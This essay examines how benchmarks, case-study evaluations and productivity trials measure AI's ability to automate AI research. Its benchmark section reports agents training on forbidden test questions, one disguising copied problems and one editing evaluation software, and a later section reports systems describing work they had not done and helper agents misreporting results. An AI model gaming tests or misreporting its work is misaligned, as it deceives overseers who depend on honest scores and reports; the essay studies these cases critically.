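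Anthropic's results look much better. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Sessions that required corrections did not count as successes. However, another Claude model judged the results, and Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are instead of by length. In its example, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two to three days. The problem came without instructions, but success was easy to recognize because the crashes would stop. The gap between 76% and 35% may therefore reflect differences in the tasks and judges as much as differences in the models.

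### What separates the score from the job

In a benchmark, someone else has already chosen the goal. Anthropic's agents also had this advantage when they worked on the safety problem Clark cites, how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

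Anthropic has also tried to score judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In a repeat of the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% shows progress on a sample of human mistakes, but does not mean that Claude generally chooses better than researchers.

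Benchmarks also give faster feedback. A PostTrainBench agent can test its model repeatedly within the ten hours, while a team that changes the training of a frontier model may wait months to learn whether the change helped.

Agents may also obtain the test answers. Rank and colleagues forbade training on the test questions and used an AI judge to check each run. The judge flagged contamination 23 times in one batch of agents. One agent loaded an entire science test and repeated it ten times so that its model would memorise it. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs, and once changed the names of functions in copied problems, apparently to hide the copying. In an early version of the benchmark, an agent edited the evaluation software to raise its own score. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the raw model's score, so cheating raised an agent's result only if the judge missed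 it. They acknowledge that the judge misses some cheating and flags some legitimate runs.

The test itself may be faulty. Clark reports that scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If the 93.9% refers to the same 500 problems, Mythos Preview failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what those tests required or remembered the original fixes.

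Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without breaking any rule. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks similar to those in PostTrainBench and recorded stronger models working on them. They then trained an open 35-billion-parameter model on 324 of the best sessions. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8%. The model did get better at post-training, a useful skill. But GPT-5.5 reached its score without this particular practice, so similar scores do not imply that the two models are equally good at the rest of research. Anyone who extends a trend line through such a jump assumes that developers can repeat it.

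### How quickly a low score can rise

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a low score as a lasting barrier. Rank and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that full automation of post-training "remains out of reach for now", but warned in the same sentence that the gap might close faster than expected. Eight months later, *TrainExplorer* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 79% of the developer's improvement on one of the four models.

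Scores have risen faster in other fields. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. It also claims 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which the best score in March 2026 was 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, obtained the 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed, and 62.7% with its own standard software. Even the lower figure is a huge rise in six months. Neither benchmark tests AI research, but on both, the low early scores were a very poor guide to how soon high scores would follow.

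Part of the reason is that steady improvement makes scores rise unevenly if the success rate follows the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its tasks. An improvement that raises a score from 0.5% to 5% looks minor. A second improvement of the same size raises it to about 36%, and a third to about 85%. After that, the score rises more slowly again, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

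### What a saturated benchmark says about a date

An automated AI researcher needs many abilities, so it cannot arrive before the last of them does. If T is the date of the milestone and T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which AI acquires each necessary ability, then:

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A saturated benchmark, if its scores are genuine, shows that AI has already mastered one of the required abilities. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master research code in 2026, the interpretation of experiments in 2028 and the choice of research questions in 2034. The milestone then arrives in 2034 at the earliest. If AI masters research code a year sooner, that date does not change unless better code also helps AI acquire the other abilities sooner.

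A benchmark result should move a forecast only to the extent that the tested ability had seemed likely to arrive last. Forecasters who expect an automated researcher in 2028 and those who expect one in 2045 could both have predicted that agents would learn to rerun a paper's code, which is what CORE-Bench tests. Its saturation is therefore about equally likely under either forecast (a likelihood ratio close to one) and gives neither group much reason to change its date. CORE-Bench also can't measure how much models have improved since, because its scores have almost no room left to rise.

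A low score supports a later date for automation if the ability it measures is necessary for AI research and the score has stayed low through several generations of models. A single low score at a benchmark's launch is weak evidence. PostTrainBench would be more informative if agents had to produce one model that matched the developers' version on all seven tests, because that is much closer to what the developers do.

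## Open-ended research tests, and how much two cases can prove

Benchmarks leave out the parts of research that a computer cannot score, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question or when to abandon an idea that isn't working. People usually have to judge whether agents can do these things, which is slow and leaves room for dispute.

Some developers have relied on peer review, in which experts assess a paper for a conference without knowing who wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attempts from 2025. Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system had run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Another company, Intology, reported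 that ACL, a language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

One acceptance in three attempts is weak evidence of how good the system is. The 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Workshops also usually have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, and peer review is erratic. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another leading conference, gave the same papers to two committees. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in. METR similarly warned in a July 2026 note that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes.

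Kirgis and colleagues propose a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can break a language model's persona (a stable pattern in how it behaves) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. It had to work without knowing the right answers and exploit something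 particular to this type of model.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, extra credit for chips, its own computer and full internet access. They started with five days, and the team added a sixth when both agents submitted drafts that had scored below the bar in the agents' own reviews.

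The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers without human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted what would go wrong had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Apart from the extension, the team stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for more readable drafts.

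The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits without a principled reason. It then trained models on text typical of each trait and measured success by counting words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could.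 Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also thought the paper's one positive proposal largely repeated earlier work.

The logs show that the trouble started when the agents tested their first ideas on small or synthetic datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. Both graders found these ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course again, though it had more than 100 hours left.

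The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which saw only the paper and never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the study. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them unread.

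To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of that time trying out hypotheses, so it had little money left to test the one it chose or to write the paper. It found real data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data, but it still made no new contribution. AI agents therefore don't always leave money unspent, but both of these agents planned poorly, which left their tests too weak to support a conclusion.

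### What the press and the researchers concluded

R&D World asked whether AI would soon be able to build AI and answered, "Maybe not quite as soon as some pundits have expected". Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026) went further, claiming in its headline that a study had shown AI was not ready to replace scientists in original research, although both of the study's questions came from AI research.

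The researchers' own claims are usually more careful. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan presented the study in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, under the unqualified title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but the subtitle calls it "early evidence from two case studies" and the essay describes the findings as tentative. The paper similarly offers early evidence that current models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". Two failures can support the claim that current models usually fail at such questions, but not the claim that they cannot solve them.

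The researchers claim less about self-improvement than the press coverage implies. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on measurable goals. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still greatly speed up AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this. They expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but do not think it will lead to broad self-improvement. The experiment did not test their view of how AI progress works.

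### The arithmetic of two rejections

Suppose every paper by an agent has the same chance p of acceptance, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that reviewers reject two papers out of two is (1 − p)². The highest acceptance rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes two rejections a 5% event:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%

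Two failures in two attempts are too few to rule out that agents write acceptable papers three times out of four, or to show that they do worse than people. If a conference accepts 25% of submissions, two randomly chosen human papers both fail 56% of the time (0.75²). An agent that never wrote an acceptable paper would always fail both times, so two failures are only about 1.8 times as likely from that agent as from one that matches the average submission.

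Two rejections can refute an extremely confident forecast. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, which implies about a 49% chance of two rejections. One collaborator said 95%, which would make two rejections a 1-in-400 event.

The scores are more informative than the verdicts because both papers fell well short of the line, which lies between 3 and 4 on the six-point scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one human submission in five would score 2 or lower. Two human submissions would then both score that low 4% of the time, and the likelihood ratio favouring an agent that always scores this badly over one that matches human submissions would be 25. The real ratio depends on how these graders would have scored human papers, and experts who have spent months on a question may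 well be harsher than ordinary reviewers.

The logs record hundreds of decisions in each run, so they provide evidence that a tally of papers misses by treating six days of work as one observation. The agents could have spent more money and had time to start again, and their reviewers had told them about many of the flaws, so the failures can't be blamed simply on a lack of money, time or feedback. The same pattern of weak tests and early commitment appeared on both questions, in two earlier trial runs and with a second company's model. This recurring cause is a better reason to expect failure on a third question than the two rejections are.

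Even so, the hundreds of decisions are not independent observations, because one bad choice on the first day can cause most of the later bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues also had to decide which patterns in the logs mattered, and they admit that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations.

### Graders, questions and missing comparisons

The two graders, both coauthors of the study, worked separately. Each marked only one paper, so nobody can check how closely they would agree on the same one. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the experiment, also coauthored the original alarm paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

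The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each already favoured an answer to the question. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer could not have held that against it. But the main objections do not depend on taste. One is that a few failed attempts do not prove a task impossible, and the agent's own reviewer had made nearly the same criticism. Bias might explain why a paper scored 1 instead of 2, but it is unlikely to have caused a good paper to be rejected.

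The choice of questions matters more. Both came from empirical papers aimed at a top conference, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on incremental work. The alarm question also presupposed that a solution existed. The agent had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed it towards claiming the task was impossible. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so its results were partly right even though its conclusion was wrong.

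The study describes both original papers as submissions, so it does not show that they would have met the standard the agents failed to reach. According to the study, a good paper can easily be unlucky at NeurIPS.

The study also had no people attempt the same questions in six days with the same budget. The original researchers worked for months and used far more chip time, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. Without human teams for comparison, we can't tell whether agents are worse researchers than people or six days is too short for anyone. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would have changed little, because the agents left resources unused and the graders complained about judgement, not the number of experiments. Their explanation of why the agents failed is convincing, but it doesn't establish how often people would have succeeded.

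Each run also tested a model together with the software around it. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Only one of the 12 collaborators ruled out in advance that better software could fix a failure. The second run in Codex makes the software a less likely explanation for failure, although the team spent less time tuning that set-up. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

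Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including Opus 4.8 and several successors, 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, according to Inc. Russia. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 also failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers out of 15 that passed this check, GPT-5.6 Sol six, Claude Opus 5.5 four and Opus 4.8 none.

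Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. If the ranking is roughly right, agents' reporting became much more honest within a few months, but they still did not fully succeed. These problems were not about AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI research. But it makes it unlikely that Kirgis and colleagues happened to pick the only two questions that agents can't answer.

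The integrity result also differs from that of the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake or hide results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught each case. Agents' honesty may therefore depend heavily on whether the process includes checks.

### Does a measurable goal make the difference?

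Agents have done much better when they had a number to improve. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text, with everything else held fixed. The agent's mixture scored 62.8%, compared with 58.8% for the best one people had built after more than 200,000 chip-hours. The agent also challenged some of their earlier findings and discovered flaws in the tests. It had an advantage because it could start from what people had learned in those 200,000 hours, but it was still doing real research.

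Anthropic's agents also had the advantage of a measurable goal when they outdid two researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their method did not carry over to a production model, so agents given a measurable goal can evidently find a solution that works in the test but fails elsewhere.

A test from Epoch AI shows that AI models can fall far short of human researchers even when they have a number to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had recent models try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had to match the improvement that the human method had achieved. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement.

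This result covers only one invention, so the sample is small, as in the shadow evaluations, although a percentage gives more information than a rejection. It also compares agents with a human success that Owen and Bye chose after the fact. Researchers publish the methods that worked, and most people who tried to invent one of similar value would also fail. The 15% shows that agents could not match a good human idea on demand, but it doesn't measure how often people could.

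A small contest between AI models to train an image classifier as quickly as possible suggests why a score helps on some problems and not on others. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two of the models improved the starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both had considered training on smaller images at first, which was a better idea, but neither tried it. Claude Fable tried it and broke the record.

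A score measures how well an agent's last attempt worked. That is enough when many small adjustments add up to a good result, as with a data mixture. When progress requires a new idea, the agent must also choose which idea to test properly, and scores for past attempts help little with that choice. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same trouble, giving up good early ideas after poor tests. Fable's record shows that this is not a fixed limit of AI models, at least on a small problem where each attempt takes few resources.

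A much larger experiment also found that novelty was the weak point. In Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere describe 936 agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, many of them about language models. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

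With samples that large, chance cannot explain the gap in novelty. The higher marks for rigour are less reliable. At least some of the ratings came from a language model that read only the text, and the researchers found that text-only reviews missed errors that running the code exposed. This may be why their agents scored well on clarity and rigour while Africa and Nguyen gave such low marks, although the two projects also used different agents and questions. If the papers in the 20% were any good, agents working without a measurable goal already produce some new ideas, but it is still unclear how often those ideas are worth having.

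Developers might also make open-ended research a measurable goal. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, they could use its verdicts as a reward to train agents to write better papers. Kirgis and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since the AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. But one of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The reviewer would have to recognise good papers too before developers could train on its verdicts.

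### What a more decisive study would need

The simplest improvement is more questions. Eleven rejections in a row would put the upper limit on the agents' acceptance rate below 25%, and 29 would put it below 10%. At $3,000 each, 30 questions would cost $90,000 in model use, a small sum for an AI company or a large foundation. Expert time is scarcer. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs for its two case studies, so reading the logs for 30 questions as carefully would take more than 1,500 hours, plus the days that each grader needs.

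Human teams should work on the same questions with the same time and money, and graders should read both sets of papers without knowing which is which. If people succeed a quarter of the time and agents one time in 20, then in a study of 30 questions people would get about seven or eight acceptances and agents one or two. With two questions, the most likely result for both groups is no acceptances. An editor might have to rewrite every paper in a common style, because Africa and Nguyen both complained about prose that an experienced reader could probably recognise as a machine's.

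Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the questions, preferably by drawing them at random from a large pool of submissions. Some of the questions should turn out to have no good answer, and agents should be able to report that they failed. Otherwise researchers can't distinguish an agent that gives up too early from one that correctly recognises a dead end.

A forecast also needs a rate of improvement, which one round of tests cannot provide. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly. Each round will need new questions, because models can look up the old ones once the papers are public. If the new questions are easier, higher scores could be mistaken for progress, so the researchers would have to test some older models on them too. Opus 4.8's failures in 2026 will be more useful for forecasting 2028 if its successors have attempted the same questions.

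Before each round, forecasters who expect automation early and those who expect it late should also predict the success rate of the next generation of models, so that the result can be evidence for one side or the other. The survey of 12 collaborators was a start, but it covered only what agents could do in June 2026.

Finally, some of the questions should come from AI companies. A company could give agents problems that its researchers have recently solved but not published, as they stood before the solution. The company already knows which solutions improved its main training run, so it could test the agents' proposals the same way. That would show whether agents can do the open-ended research that advances frontier models, while papers written for a conference give only indirect evidence.

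## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

An agent that fails at a research project on its own can still help a person finish one sooner. Measuring this uplift means comparing how long the work takes with AI to how long it would have taken without, but nobody can observe both for the same piece of work. A randomised trial gets around this by randomly assigning when people may use AI. Weaker methods include comparing output before and after people adopted AI and asking them how much it helps. The AI companies' figures come from these weaker methods, while METR's trials studied open-source programmers.

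### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

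The team compared the two sets of tasks with a regression:

log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(time the programmer expected to need without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The last term corrects for task difficulty, which mattered because the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. Tasks took 34% longer with AI before this correction and 19% longer after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

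The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%. Screen recordings show that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Even so, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, and some said the work took less effort with it.

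The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with models that are now several generations old. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant to any survey that asks people how much AI helps them. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

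### Why 246 tasks cannot make up for 16 programmers

AI may help one programmer and hinder another. If its effect varies between people with a standard deviation τ, and the time for a task varies with a standard deviation σ for other reasons, then the uncertainty in the average effect is roughly:

variance = τ²/(number of programmers) + 4σ²/(number of tasks)

Giving each programmer more tasks reduces only the error from variation between tasks. Suppose the effect of AI varies between programmers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 16 programmers, that variation alone leaves a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if each completes a million tasks. Halving the margin would take 64 programmers.

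The formula also assumes that the programmers are a random sample, but Becker and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and by approaching contributors to popular projects. The trial is therefore good evidence about these 16 people but much weaker evidence about programmers in general. The confidence interval became somewhat wider when the team allowed for the choice of programmers as well as tasks.

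One of the study's side results shows how unreliable findings from a few people can be. Programmers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, but only one person was in that group. After publication, a second programmer told the team that he had misreported his experience and belonged there too. With his tasks included, the speed-up fell to about zero.

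The trial is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI researchers. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Much experimental code at an AI company may be closer to those cases.

### The programmers who would not work without AI

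METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
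| Second trial, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects some social media posts that presented the second trial as showing an 18% productivity boost. The 18% comes from the ten returning programmers alone, and both intervals in that trial include a possible slowdown.

The bigger problem is that the trial missed work that programmers did not want to do without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to do such tasks without AI.

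His example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AI cuts one of a programmer's tasks from 20 hours to two and saves 5% on another 20 hours of work. If the programmer withholds the first task from the trial, the measured time falls only from 20 hours to 19. With that task included, it would have fallen from 40 hours to 21, making him almost twice as fast.

The measured speed-up may be too low because programmers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save exceptional amounts of time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for signs of this bias in the tasks they did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save substantially more time. If the withheld tasks resembled the latter group, the bias would be modest, but AI would probably have saved even more time on them. TFD also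 estimates a 25% speed-up for the programmer who gained most, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is likely to be partly luck.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these programmers. It also found that task times had become an unreliable measure, because some of them worked on an unrelated task while an agent was busy. METR's *Progress Report* for that winter concludes more firmly that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". Interviews with the programmers support that view, but the intervals around the estimates do not establish it.

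Every remedy METR has proposed has a drawback. METR could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone fixed tasks, which would be less realistic than work people chose themselves. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Programmers could then no longer withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and a precise result would require many more programmers.

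### More code does not mean more finished work

Studies of ordinary work can cover far more people because nobody has to give up AI. Becker and colleagues cite earlier field studies that found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and code submissions. These counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

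Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases are closer to a finished product than coding activity is, though one release can contain more improvements than another. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat extra code as extra output. In AI research, the equivalent of a release would be an improvement that a company adopts in its main training run, and no company publishes a count of those.

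Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share measures who writes the code, so it can rise even if the company gets no more done. Google DeepMind, for example, found no significant speedup in its research as a whole, although AI wrote most of its production code.

Anthropic's automation index covers research work as well as code. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and supervision took no time, people could finish the work 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Supervision does take time, so the gain would be smaller. The share could also rise because Claude does many extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

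Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. A model that too often rates Claude as leading a project would inflate the index, and a later model that rates projects differently could change the score. Researchers could check for this by rating a sample of projects themselves without seeing the model's ratings. Until then, the rise is better evidence that Anthropic delegates more work to Claude than it is of how much faster its researchers have become.

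### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic also reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the real productivity gain unclear. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate it, using a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

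If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, so eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

The model assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a team can test two designs instead of spending a week arguing over them. Kwa checks how much this assumption affects the result by using a more general model, in which σ measures how easily code replaces other work. The uplift is 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2.

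The two results are so close because both must account for the same eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers should spend little time on it, so AI must have made them at least 23 times as fast at coding to produce that much. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they should spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough. The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence that occurs when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

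This reasoning assumes that the code researchers write is worth their time. Kwa argues that if code could not replace other work at all, researchers would never have written more than twice as much of it. Someone who believes that thinking is the bottleneck could accept the same formula and conclude that researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need. Kwa acknowledges this possibility, noting that his colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. He adds that people may code more because it has become fun.

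AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers added roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if he uses the middle of that range and also assumes that AI helps less with important code. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase in output, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

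Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, disagrees. In a comment that Kwa reproduces, he suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless, leaving only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush mainly objects that Kwa draws too much from a single metric. The metric also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who work on products, and Kwa accepts that research has gained less if the uplift is concentrated in other jobs.

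The weakest part of the estimate is β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, eight times as much code doubles research output, and if they spent two-thirds, it quadruples it. Demirer and colleagues' results point to a lower value, since a 180% rise in activity with a 30% rise in releases corresponds to a β of about a quarter. At that value, Anthropic's eightfold increase would mean an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is rough, because 180% was the largest effect they found and their programmers were not AI researchers.

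Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above two. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, his basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, which Kwa finds compatible with his estimate because progress also depends on computing power.

### Asking the people who do the work

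Surveys can include all the ways AI helps, but the answers depend on how people interpret the question. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value it let them produce. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

The difference can be much larger. A researcher might spend half of an eight-hour day on core work, which AI makes 1.5 times as fast, and half on extras such as dashboards, which it makes 22.5 times as fast. She gets through 96 hours' worth of tasks, so she can truthfully claim to be 12 times as fast. If an hour's worth of extras has 5% of the value of an hour's worth of core work, she produces only 1.3 times as much value as she would without AI. If it has 20% of the value, she produces three times as much.

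Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked into the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The sample is also probably unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

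Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have usually been smaller. The surveys about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, though a later Slack poll about Mythos Preview had 130. According to Kwa, the median employee reported producing four times as much in March 2026.

In the survey that METR criticised in May 2026, Anthropic instead asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

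METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that requires stronger safeguards, and the key table described abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially answered above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, but one had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the model was not close to automating research, but based that view on outside evidence.

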